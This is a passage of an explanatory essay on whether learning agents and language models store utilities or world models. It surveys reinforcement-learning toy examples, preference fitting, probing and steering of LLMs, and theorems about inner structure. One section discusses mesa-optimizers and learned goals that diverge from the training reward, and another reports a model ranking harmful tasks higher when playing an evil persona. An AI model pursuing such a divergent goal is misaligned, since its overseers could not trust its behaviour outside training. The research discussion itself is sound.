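| Its choice if someone swaps the drinks and corrects the planner's map | Left | Right, until it has more training | Right, until it has more training |

Nobody could recover the rewards from θ. The average change in θ depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 10.4 and 10 would have pushed θ upwards at the same average rate. With rewards of 1 and 0, θ would also have reached 4.6, but sooner.

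If an engineer subtracts 0.5 from the value learner's estimate for the right button, the estimate falls below 0.6 and the robot switches to coffee, as we would expect if tea had become worth that much less. If the engineer subtracts 0.5 from θ, the policy-gradient learner still chooses tea. But even the value learner stores estimates for the buttons, not for the drinks, so it would keep pressing the right button after someone swapped the drinks.

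### Rewards and stored goals

The rewards came from the training program. After training, an engineer can delete that program and both learners will go on choosing as before. The rewards helped cause what the learners store, but the learners need not store the rewards themselves. The value learner keeps an estimate of them because its designer chose to make it learn that way.

A trained agent might also store a goal that differs from the reward. The right button always gave tea during training, so "press the right button" and "press the button that gives tea" would have earned the same rewards. A larger network with a camera could have learned either goal. Its training score would not show which it had learned, but swapping the drinks might.

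Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, learn to predict text and then usually get further training based on people's ratings of their answers. Developers sometimes train a separate "reward model" to imitate those ratings. The reward model contains a kind of utility for guiding the chatbot's text, but this does not show that the chatbot has the same utility, or any utility at all.

### A definition that requires a stored objective

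In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A learning algorithm meets this definition because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. If the network it produces also runs this kind of search, they call the algorithm the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer.

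The planner is an optimizer, although it searches over only two buttons. The algorithm that trained the policy-gradient learner was also an optimizer, but the robot it produced is not, because the robot doesn't search over options and has no objective to score them by. Averager is plausibly an optimizer and Lookup is not, even though they make the same choice from every pair. So neither a behavioural test nor a representation theorem could establish that a system is an optimizer in this sense.

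Hubinger and colleagues looked beyond behaviour for a practical reason. They worried that safety properties of a base optimizer might not carry over to a mesa-optimizer, and they asked when training would produce one and what its objective would be. The definition is a reasonable way to pick out systems for which those questions arise, but claiming that a particular network is a mesa-optimizer requires evidence from inside it. Because the definition depends on what counts as explicit, the dispute over Balance applies to it too. A network could pursue a goal very competently without meeting the definition.

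### Fitting utilities to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utilities in language models, although nobody had built any into them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Models struggle to use a rating scale consistently, as *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) explains, and asking for comparisons avoids this problem.

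The researchers asked about each selected pair 20 times, ten times in each order. There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so they used a procedure that concentrates on pairs whose current estimates are close and on outcomes with few comparisons. By default it needs about 9,000 pairs.

The models did not always give the same answer to the same question, so Mazeika and colleagues fitted a random utility model. It treats the utility of an outcome as varying from one occasion to the next, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the language model picks *x* over *y* is then

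P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If tea has a mean of 1, coffee has a mean of 0.6 and both have a variance of 0.08, the fraction is 0.4/0.4 = 1, and the model should pick tea about 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible.

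The sizes of the gaps between these numbers come from how often the model contradicts itself, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived theirs from preferences among gambles. Mazeika and colleagues separately compared the utility fitted to each gamble with the average utility of its prizes, and found that the two were closer in models that did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

The fitted utilities predicted new choices well, at least in the larger models. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, Mazeika and colleagues report 92.0% accuracy on pairs left out of the fitting. The same procedure scored 50.3% on a simulated chooser that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

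As with Lookup, this coherence could come from outside the model. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resemble each other, and they suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text. In an appendix they describe utilities as a "coordinate system" for whatever values an agent holds, which is a fair description of what a fit provides. The paper's larger claim, that value systems have emerged inside the models, needs more evidence than a fit.

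### Probing the hidden states

Mazeika and colleagues examined the hidden states of some of the models. Each layer of a language model produces a hidden state, a list of often thousands of numbers, as the model processes a text. The researchers gave the models one outcome at a time and trained linear probes to predict that outcome's mean utility and variance from the hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number in the list by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The researchers then checked how well the predicted utilities accounted for the model's choices.

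Mazeika and colleagues tried this on three of Meta's Llama models, with about 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The best probe for the smallest model had an accuracy close to the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy improved with model size and in deeper layers, and for the largest model it approached that of the utilities fitted directly to the choices. They concluded that the hidden states of large models contain representations of utility.

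The probes had only one outcome as input, so they did not pick up a comparison between two options. In this respect the larger models look more like Averager than like Balance. But a hidden state contains a lot of information about the text, and a probe might predict that a model prefers curing a disease to receiving a mug just from information about diseases and mugs. Larger models represent the meaning of a text in more detail, which would also help the probe. The result shows that an observer can decode the utilities, which is the weakest of the four tests for explicit storage.

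### Rewording the question and changing the role

There is little point in looking for where a model stores its preferences if they change whenever someone rephrases the question. Mazeika and colleagues tested for such changes in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typos, rewording the request, replacing the labels "A" and "B" with others, and putting the questions after long passages of unrelated code. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with one another. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a forum post, reports a correlation of 0.94 between its original task utilities and those from three repeat runs.

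The order of the options sometimes affected the choice. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first, but it consistently preferred $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and they found that averaging over both orders made the utilities fit much better. A small constant bias towards "A" would produce the same answers, since it would decide the choice only when the options were nearly equal. On either explanation, $3,000 and the car are worth about the same to the model.

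Preferences are much less stable when the model takes on a different role. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to choose between tasks while playing various characters. When it was told that it was a helpful assistant, its utilities stayed almost the same, correlating at 0.975 with those it had without the instruction. When it was told to play an evil character, the correlation was −0.146. Mazeika and colleagues had used role-play to simulate politicians, and the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* argues that the setting in which people use a model also reshapes its preferences.

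So the fitted utilities seem to belong to a model in a particular role, not to the model alone. This is evidence against a single fixed list of utilities, but not against storage itself, since people also want different things at work and at home. Anyone looking for a stored utility has to look while the model is playing the relevant role.

### Utilities that don't motivate

The sharpest criticism of these results concerns whether the utilities influence behavior outside the questions used to measure them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the fitting on seven newer models, with outcomes such as saving lives in different countries or adopting various policies. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of new choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary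 competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Each task had two versions, one with an outcome the model ranked high and one with an outcome it ranked low. Three other language models judged which entry was better without knowing which outcome was at stake.

If the utilities motivated the models, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

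The models could have written better entries. Entries written after an appeal to make a real effort beat entries written without one 76.8% of the time, and this effect was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Telling the models that they were "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped. Entries were worse when the prize would fund something plainly harmful than when the instructions mentioned no prize. The models therefore responded to some information about consequences, but not to their own rankings.

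Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices should not be taken as evidence that preferences affect behaviour in other settings. This is right, but their result doesn't rule out stored utilities. Averager stores utilities, but nothing in it connects them to effort, so liking tea wouldn't lead it to make a better cup. A language model could likewise store the value of an outcome in a state that affects its answers to "A or B?" and nothing else. That would be a very limited kind of preference, closer to an instruction for answering one type of question than to a desire that can combine with many beliefs.

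### Steering choices with a probe

Mazeika and colleagues also changed the preferences of the 8-billion-parameter Llama by retraining it to answer like a simulated assembly of citizens. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This doesn't show that the model stores utilities, because retraining can adjust a whole network, and an engineer could also give Lookup new preferences by rewriting enough of its table. To find out whether a model uses the information they have found with a probe, researchers have to alter that information directly.

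Gilg and colleagues measured preferences over 6,000 tasks, such as maths problems and requests for stories, by giving a model two tasks at a time and letting it choose which to complete. They fitted utilities to these choices, then trained linear probes to predict the utilities from the model's hidden states. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 on topics absent from the probe's training.

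Comparison probes trained on the output of a separate network that encodes the meaning of text did worse than the original probes, which suggests that the originals did not rely only on what the tasks were about. The original probes also responded when the preferences changed but the task did not. For example, after an instruction such as "you adore cheese", their scores for tasks about cheese rose roughly in line with the model's choices. When Gemma played the evil character, the original probe scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, reversing the usual order, while the comparison probe showed no such reversal. In Qwen, the gap between the original probe's scores for harmful and harmless tasks narrowed but did not reverse.

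A probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and moving a hidden state along it raises the predicted utility. Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by moving its hidden states along this direction for the words describing one task and the opposite way for the words describing the other. As they varied the steering strength from one extreme to the other, the probability that Gemma chose the first task went from about 0.01 to 0.99. Steering along a random direction had no effect.

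This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that something along this direction affects the choice, but it doesn't yet show that this something is a value. An engineer could produce the same swing in the policy-gradient learner by moving θ from −4.6 to 4.6, and θ is only a tendency to press a button. Steering might also work by making a task more prominent, which Gilg and colleagues don't entirely rule out. Similarly, the monkeys' neural activity might have reflected attention rather than value. The direction also separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than the model's preference for a task.

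Gilg and colleagues found no comparable effect in Qwen, even though the probe predicted its preferences better than Gemma's. Qwen may not use the information, or the probe may have found the wrong direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, for truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for detecting a concept differed from the best one for changing it in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. A failure to steer along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that a model stores no values. Gilg and colleagues also found several unrelated directions that track preferences, and they claim only that Gemma has at least one such representation.

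A more demanding experiment would check how much steering changes choices, as well as whether it changes them in the expected way. When an engineer raises Averager's utility for coffee from 0.6 to 0.8, coffee overtakes every gamble worth between 0.6 and 0.8 and no others. If a direction in Gemma carries the value of a task, steering one task by a measured amount should make it overtake only the tasks whose fitted utilities lie in the corresponding range. A general push towards choosing the steered task could raise the probability of choosing it from 0.01 to 0.99 without producing that pattern.

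## Theorems that draw conclusions about inner structure

Experiments on monkeys and language models examine one system at a time. A theorem could show that every agent of some kind must have a certain inner structure, but it would need stronger premises than the classic representation theorems, which assume only that an agent's preferences are coherent. Several researchers have added the premise that the agent succeeds at something. For example, a robot that reliably gets tea from an unreliable machine must be responding to facts about the machine, so perhaps it must hold those facts in some form. Most of these theorems concern what an agent knows, not what it wants, but they help show how much a proof can establish about an agent's inner structure.

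### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator whose actions combine with events in a system to produce an outcome. Suppose a drinks machine receives cold water half the time and warm water the other half, and its heater can run on high or low. Heating cold water on high or warm water on low makes hot tea. Heating cold water on low makes lukewarm tea, and heating warm water on high makes it boil over.

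Conant and Ashby measured success by entropy, which is higher when the outcome is less predictable. A heater that always runs on high makes hot tea half the time and makes it boil over the other half, so the entropy is one bit. A heater that runs on high for cold water and on low for warm water always makes hot tea, so the entropy is zero.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator responds to each event in the system with a single action. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responded to the same event with actions that led to different outcomes. It could then shift some probability towards whichever outcome was already at least as common as the other, which always lowers the entropy of the outcomes. For example, two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of one bit, but a 60–40 split has only 0.97. The original regulator was therefore not optimal. An optimal regulator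 can still vary its response to an event if the actions lead to the same outcome, but the simplest one doesn't.

Conant and Ashby called this mapping from events to actions a model, and concluded that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment. But a mapping can assign the same action to every event. Suppose an engineer fits the heater with a cut-out, so that running it on high always makes hot tea. A heater stuck on high is now optimal, and no regulator could be simpler. It therefore counts as a model of the incoming water, although it has no sensor. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models* and deny that a fixed response is meaningful evidence of a model. The measure of success is also odd, since a machine that always served cold tea would have an entropy of zero too.

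Even when the heater has to respond to the water, the theorem relates the water to what the heater does and describes nothing in between. Conant and Ashby also admitted that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, though they considered those regulators unnecessarily complex.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues proved a version that covers every good regulator, including animals that regulate their own bodies, in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025). An observer first decides which states of the agent and its environment count as success. The observer then looks for a set of successful states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. Within that set, the observer interprets each state of the agent as the belief that the environment is in one of the states that can occur with it. For instance, a thermostat that keeps a room between 19°C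 and 25°C might be on only when the room is below 22°C. The observer can then interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is between 19°C and 22°C. Virgo and colleagues proved that beliefs assigned this way always change consistently as the agent receives new inputs.

A doorstop passes this test. It has only one state, so the observer attributes to it a single, unchanging belief that the door is where it should be. Virgo and colleagues accept this result but call the model trivial. A detective who eliminates suspects would have a far more interesting model. They also hold that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, and that another observer could attribute different beliefs to the same system. Their theorem, much like the formal results about the intentional stance, is so general because it makes no claim about a stored model.

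### Wentworth's selection theorems

In 2021 the AI researcher John Wentworth proposed a research programme based on what he called selection theorems. Evolution, machine learning and competition between traders all keep some agents and discard others. A selection theorem shows what the surviving agents are like in a broad class of environments. Wentworth wanted to find their "type signature", a programmer's term for the kinds of input and output a function has. For an agent, this would include what data structures represent its goals and its picture of the world, and how these interact. He doubted that utility functions were quite the right form for goals.

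*Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction to the programme, describes two robots that mop and polish floors. The first wants a polished floor until it has polished it, then wants the polish off, so it never leaves the room. If someone holds a photograph of another room up to its camera, it behaves as if it were in that room. The second robot ranks rooms consistently and remembers where it is. An owner who keeps only the robots that work well will end up with robots like the second.

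The theorems proved so far are weaker than this example suggests. Arguments like the money pump count as selection theorems, because agents with incoherent preferences lose resources to agents with coherent ones. But these arguments show only that the surviving agents choose as expected utility maximisers would, and both Lookup and Averager do that. According to *Understanding Selection Theorems*, it is still an open question whether behaving like an agent requires having the internal structure of one.

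One of Wentworth's examples does constrain what the survivors value. Suppose traders bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A trader who maximises expected wealth stakes everything on heads each time, and has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten bets. In the long run, traders who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth will almost certainly grow rich fastest. This rule is called the Kelly criterion, and with this coin it means staking a fifth of their money on heads each time. Selection therefore favours a particular utility function for money. But a trader could follow the rule "bet a fifth on heads" without storing a logarithm or a utility of any kind.

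Wentworth did reach a conclusion about inner states in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), by adding premises about memory. Suppose a robot reads a delivery note in the morning, throws it away, and serves drinks in the afternoon. The note is about a sealed urn that contains either tea or water, and there are four possible notes:

| Note | Chance that the urn contains tea | If a customer offers coffee for the urn (utility 0.6) | If a customer offers juice for the urn (utility 0.2) |
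|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | Keep the urn | Keep the urn |
| Second | 0.7 | Keep the urn | Keep the urn |
| Third | 0.4 | Swap | Keep the urn |
| Fourth | 0.1 | Swap | Swap |

Tea is worth 1 and water 0, so the urn's expected utility equals the chance that it contains tea. To respond correctly to both offers, the robot has to remember whether that chance was 0.7, 0.4 or 0.1. If it keeps as little as possible in memory, it will not distinguish the first note from the second. Its memory will therefore have exactly three states, one for each probability.

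Wentworth proved in general that an agent's memory corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign, provided that the agent chooses optimally, gets its information in stages and stores as little as it can. Its later decisions must also be varied enough. If customers only ever offered coffee, for example, the robot could manage with two memory states.

This is a conclusion about the inside of an agent, because the robot no longer has the note and can use only what it kept. But the proof does not establish what form the three states take. They could be the numerals 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, three positions of a switch, or a red, a green and a blue light.

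### Recovering a world model from a policy

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind concluded that, under certain assumptions, an agent cannot be good at many different tasks without learning how its environment works. Rodney Brooks had suggested that it could, since an agent can use the world as its own best model.

The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always see the current one. From any state, some sequence of actions can lead to any other. The probability that an action in one state leads to another state, called a transition probability, never changes. A world model is an approximation of all these probabilities.

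The agent receives a goal and chooses an action based on that goal and everything that has happened so far. It never chooses at random. A goal can have several steps, which the agent must complete in order, and there can be alternative ways to meet it. For example, a maintenance robot might meet its goal either by repairing a machine through a fixed series of actions or by finding an engineer. For every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

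To see how the recovery works, suppose the right button on a drinks machine gives tea with probability 0.7 and water otherwise. An observer who does not know this sets the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- Press the button ten times and get tea at most *r* times.
- Press the button ten times and get tea more than *r* times.

If *r* is 6, the first alternative has a 35% chance of success and the second has 65%, so a perfect agent pursues the second. If *r* is 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it pursues the first. The observer sets the goal for each value of *r* and sees the agent switch to the first alternative at 7. It would switch there only if the probability of tea were between about 0.645 and 0.74. With a hundred presses, the agent would switch at 70, which narrows the range to about 0.694–0.704.

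An imperfect agent may switch in slightly the wrong place, but not by much if it succeeds nearly as often as possible. If *P* is the true transition probability, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered value is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

When the probability is 0.7 and goals have up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.068 for an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, and at most 0.092 for one that achieves only half the best possible rate. An agent that can pursue goals with many steps therefore has to respond to accurate probabilities even if it often fails.

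The theorem requires long goals. To get tea from the next press, an agent only has to know which button is more likely to give it. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for immediate goals need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. They also tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model was still low and shrank as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

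This theorem can show more than Savage's because of its premise about success. Savage's probabilities fit an agent's choices whether or not those probabilities are accurate, and one can fit probabilities and utilities even to an agent that presses buttons at random. Random pressing would not succeed at goals with a hundred steps. But the premise is very demanding, because an agent with perfectly coherent preferences and false beliefs might not succeed in the actual environment.

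### Nayebi's two-way bets

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakened the assumptions. The agent may choose at random, and only its average performance matters, so it can do badly on some goals if it does well on most.

Nayebi treats each goal as a bet between two alternatives. Before it starts, the agent commits itself to "at most *r*" or "more than *r*" by its first action. The agent's regret is the proportion of the best possible chance of success that it loses. Let *m* be the bet's margin, meaning how far the chance of the better alternative is above one half, and let *w* be the probability that the agent picks the worse one. Then

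regret = *w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*).

Suppose the alternatives succeed with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, so the margin is ¼, and the agent picks the worse one 3% of the time. Its probability of success is 0.97 × 0.75 + 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.735, which is 2% less than the best possible 0.75. The formula gives the same answer, 0.03 × ⅔ = 0.02. Regret on clear-cut bets therefore limits how often the agent can be wrong about them. It hardly constrains choices between bets that are close to a coin flip, because a mistake there barely lowers the probability of success.

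The observer recovers each transition probability by counting how often the agent bets on "more than *r*" as *r* varies. To limit the error, Nayebi picks a margin γ and treats the bets on either side of it separately. Bets with smaller margins may all go wrong, but they occur only near the switching point, and their share of all the bets shrinks as the number of attempts *n* grows. The agent's average regret, written δ̄, limits its mistakes on the rest. The average error over all transitions is then at most

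*t*/√*n* + δ̄/*c*, plus terms that shrink in proportion to 1/*n*,

where *t* = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and *c* = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). With a margin of ¼, *t* is √3 and *c* is ⅔. For an average regret of 0.01, the leading terms are as follows:

| Attempts | *t*/√*n* | δ̄/*c* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.173 | 0.015 | 0.188 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.032 |

With the constants in the proof, the remaining terms add at most about 0.035 for 100 attempts and less than 0.001 for 10,000. The bound holds for every margin, so one can choose the margin that gives the smallest total. For 100 attempts, a margin of 0.1 reduces the leading terms to about 0.15.

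Whether an error of this size is small depends on the environment. If the button can only give tea or water, an average error of 0.19 is still informative. But in an environment with 20 states, the transition probabilities from any starting state add up to 1, so they average 0.05. An observer who guessed zero for every transition would therefore have an average error of 0.05 without looking at the agent. The proof also contains a sharper bound, which is lower when most probabilities are close to 0 or 1. For 20 states it gives at most about 0.09 for 100 attempts and 0.023 for 10,000, again leaving out the smallest terms. Since 0.09 is worse than the error from guessing zero, an agent's success at goals with 100 attempts guarantees very little about its world model in an environment of that size.

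Even a perfect recovery would leave some questions about the environment open. Suppose two machines each have two buttons and use a hidden coin toss to determine whether a button gives tea or water. In the first machine, both buttons give the same drink, while in the second, the right button gives the drink the left one would not have given. Each button gives tea half the time in both machines. If someone presses the left button and gets tea, the right button would also have given tea in the first machine but not in the second. An agent can succeed equally well with both machines without knowing which it has, so nobody could recover this difference from its behaviour.

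### Environments that the agent cannot fully see

Richens and colleagues left open the case where an agent cannot see the whole state of its environment, like the robot with the sealed urn. Nayebi shows that low average regret still requires the agent to bet correctly on most clear-cut questions about what it will observe. But we cannot infer the agent's probabilities from simple bets, because a robot should bet on tea whether the chance of tea is 0.7 or 0.9.

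An observer can recover the probabilities if the agent also chooses between a bet on tea and lottery tickets with known chances of winning. Suppose there are ten tickets, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the chance of tea is 0.7, a perfect agent prefers the bet on tea to seven of the ten, so the observer estimates 0.7. This is essentially how a theorist works out the utility of coffee from choices between coffee and gambles. With ten tickets and no regret, Nayebi's bound on the average squared error is 0.0025, or a typical error of 0.05. With an average regret of 0.01, the typical error could be as high as 0.15.

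Nayebi's theorem about memory shows more about the agent's inner structure. Suppose one delivery note makes tea 75% likely, another makes it 25% likely, and the urn looks the same in the afternoon after either note. A robot whose memory is also the same must bet the same way after both. If it always bets on tea, it does as well as it can after the first note, but after the second it succeeds a third as often as it could. Its average regret is therefore ⅓, and betting at random does not lower it. More generally, suppose we sample pairs of histories that look the same at the end, together with a bet. If the agent's average regret is 0.01, at most 3% of these samples can be ones where its memory is the same after two histories that call for opposite bets at a margin of ¼ or more.

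A successful agent must therefore have different inner states after most such pairs of histories. This is again a conclusion about inner structure, and it doesn't require the agent to be optimal or to use little memory. But an agent that kept every delivery note and never worked out a probability would also satisfy it. Nayebi rules out such extra detail by also assuming that the agent distinguishes histories only when some clear-cut bet depends on the difference. If two agents meet this condition and their regret on the same bets approaches zero, their memories match up to "invertible recoding", meaning that a fixed rule translates each agent's memory states into the other's and back again. For example, a robot with a red and a blue light would match a robot that stores 0.75 and 0.25.

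### Is the recovered model stored in the agent?

Richens and colleagues say that an agent must have learned a world model and that its policy encodes this model. Both claims are fair if they mean that the policy contains enough information to work out the model. The recovery method uses only the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues count this as an advantage because the method works even when nobody can examine the agent's inner states, but it also means that the method cannot locate the model in any of those states.

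Suppose the agent at the drinks machine has a table with eleven entries, one for each value of *r* from 0 to 10. The entries for 0 to 6 are "more than *r*" and the entries for 7 to 10 are "at most *r*". An observer can recover a probability of about 0.7 from this agent, but none of the table's entries is a probability. The observer would be decoding the model, just as one can decode the utility of coffee from Lookup. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem does not show that the agent uses a world model, for example to plan.

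The size of such tables is a good reason to expect a compact model in a successful agent, but this argument needs an extra premise about the agent's memory. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. With 100 attempts, there are 101 bets about each of them, so the table would need 202,000 entries, and a general agent must handle many other goals too. Storing 2,000 numbers and working out each bet when it comes up would take much less memory. The numbers also need not be probabilities. An agent could store the switching point for each transition, such as 70 out of 100, or spread the same information over the connections of a neural network.

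### The goal comes from outside

We can learn even less from these theorems about how agents store their preferences, because the observer supplies the goals. In the framework that Richens and colleagues use, the agent's policy takes the goal as an input at every step, along with the history, so the agent does not have to remember the goal or have already wanted it. The same agent will pursue the goal of getting tea more than seven times in one test and at most seven times in the next.

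Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a world model. Their method derives the world model from a policy and a goal. An observer who knew only the policy could not recover both the world model and the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann show how badly the goal is underdetermined when the observer cannot assume that the agent is good at pursuing it.

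Nayebi suggests that varied tasks favour inner states resembling emotions. If hidden conditions sometimes reverse the best answer to the same question, an agent with low regret must have an inner state that changes with those conditions. Nayebi compares such states to moods that affect many decisions at once. But the theorem requires only that the agent keep track of a fact about its situation. A robot could meet this requirement by remembering whether today's urn supplier is reliable, without liking or disliking anything.

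One could apply the memory argument to goals instead. Suppose a robot's owner says in the morning whether she wants tea or coffee, and gives no reminder. A robot that brings her the right drink in the afternoon must be in a different state after each instruction. This would be a result about how an agent holds a goal, but the two states could be "go left" and "go right", with no utility for either drink. To show that the robot must store how strongly its owner prefers tea, one would have to test it on later choices that depend on that strength, such as gambles between tea and water. Even then, the result would not determine how the robot encodes this information.

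### Limits on computation

The ideal agent of decision theory can work out any expected utility, however long the calculation takes. The economist Modibo Camara dropped this assumption in *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2022). He kept the expected utility axioms and added the requirement that some algorithm must be able to make the agent's choices in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

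Suppose a robot manages 50 drinks stalls and has to decide whether each will sell hot or iced drinks. Each choice makes a profit on some kinds of day and not on others. If the owner wants as many profitable stalls as possible, the robot can consider each stall separately and needs to evaluate just 100 options. But suppose she only needs at least one stall to make a profit each day. A stall that profits in the rain then adds nothing on rainy days if another stall already does, so the value of each choice depends on all the others. There are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion. For problems of this kind, computer scientists know no method that always finds the best combination without the running time exploding as the number of stalls grows, and most believe that none exists.

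Assuming a standard conjecture about which problems are hard, Camara proved that agents who satisfy all his axioms behave as if they split large decisions into smaller ones. Their utility functions must be largely separable, like that of the owner who counts profitable stalls. This constrains the utility function but not how it is stored. A robot could store a separable utility function as a list of values, as Averager does, or in the strengths of wires, as Balance does. Camara's axiom about computation requires only that a fast enough algorithm exists, and many algorithms can produce the same choices.

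Limits on time and memory rule out giant tables like Lookup's, but they also make it harder to infer a stored utility function from choices. The instruction "make sure at least one stall makes a profit" takes up almost no memory, so a robot could store it explicitly. But the robot could still be unable to find the best combination for 50 stalls, and might use a shortcut that usually works well. Camara showed that an agent with limited computing power can do better by its own objective if it uses shortcuts that violate the expected utility axioms. If the robot used such a shortcut, no utility function would fit its choices, even though it would have one in memory and be doing its best to maximise it.

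## Whether claims about storage can be added to the ideal theory

A robot can store a utility function that its choices do not fit, as the robot with 50 drinks stalls would if it relied on shortcuts. Lookup stores no utilities, but a utility function fits all its choices. Storing utilities is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for satisfying the axioms. A theorist could still try to keep the ideal theory's concept of preference and add the claim that agents explicitly represent their preferences.

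This proposal could mean that an agent stores a comparison for every pair of options, as Lookup does, or that it stores a utility for each outcome and works out comparisons when it needs them, as Averager does. Even three drinks give infinitely many lotteries, since a probability can be any number from 0 to 1. Completeness requires a ranking of every pair of lotteries, so an agent that stored each ranking separately would need infinite memory, while one that stored utilities would need only three numbers and a rule for comparing lotteries.

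Either version is consistent with the axioms, as Lookup and Averager show for the choices they face. The claim that one of them follows from the axioms is much stronger.

### Agents that make the same choices

The main argument against the stronger claim has four steps:

1. The axioms concern only an agent's preference relation, so two agents with the same preference relation either both satisfy them or both violate them.
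2. For any finite set of choices that fits expected utility, we can design agents that make all those choices but encode their preferences differently. One can use a table of the choices, and another can calculate them from stored utilities.
3. These agents have the same preference relation.
4. So if a claim about encoding is true of one of these agents and false of another, it does not follow from the axioms.

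Mathematicians used the same method to show that Euclid's parallel postulate does not follow from his other axioms. They described a geometry in which the other axioms hold and the postulate fails.

The restriction to finite sets is not important. No physical table could list every pair of lotteries over three drinks, but the ideal theory puts no limit on memory, so it allows an infinite table. Balance would not need a table if its wires could carry signals of any strength exactly.

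Step 3 is easier to dispute, because it assumes that agents with the same choices have the same preferences. This is trivially true if preferences are dispositions to choose. But if preferences are judgements about which option is better, Lookup might choose tea without judging it better than coffee. A defender of storage could then say that Lookup has no preferences, and so does not satisfy the axioms.

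This is a fair reply, but it puts the claim about storage into the meaning of "preference". We can also restate the argument for judgements. Suppose two people agree in every judgement about which drink is better, but one thinks in English sentences and the other pictures the drinks on the rungs of a ladder. Either both satisfy the axioms or both violate them. Anyone who rejects this version has to hold that a judgement must take one particular form, and the axioms give no reason to think so.

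The argument also assumes that the agents are working normally. Averager and Lookup would make different choices if an engineer altered one number in Averager and one entry in Lookup. But an agent whose choices change in this way has new preferences, and a representation theorem applies to one preference relation at a time.

Finally, the argument concerns what the axioms prove. Coherent choices could still be evidence of stored utilities. Suppose a factory gives half its robots stored utilities and produces the rest by trial and error. All the robots with stored utilities choose coherently, but only one in ten of the others does. If a robot from this factory chooses coherently, the probability that it stores utilities is

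0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 0.91.

If the other half were all copies of Balance, every robot would be coherent and the probability would stay at 0.5. So how much we can learn from coherence depends on which kinds of agent exist and how common each is, and the axioms contain no information about that.

### Agents with unlimited computation

The ideal theory also removes most of the reasons storage would matter. An agent that ranks the 1,024 possible meals in the earlier example from best to worst could store all 523,776 comparisons, or it could store only the 1,023 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking and infer the rest by transitivity.

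Suppose one agent stores a separate item for every pair of options, and another stores a shorter list from which the same comparisons follow. If both can do unlimited computation in no time, they make the same choices, because the second can derive any comparison as quickly as the first can look it up. Kirsh ties explicitness to ease of use, so on his account both agents explicitly represent every comparison. Dennett's definition still distinguishes them, because only the first has a separate item for each pair.

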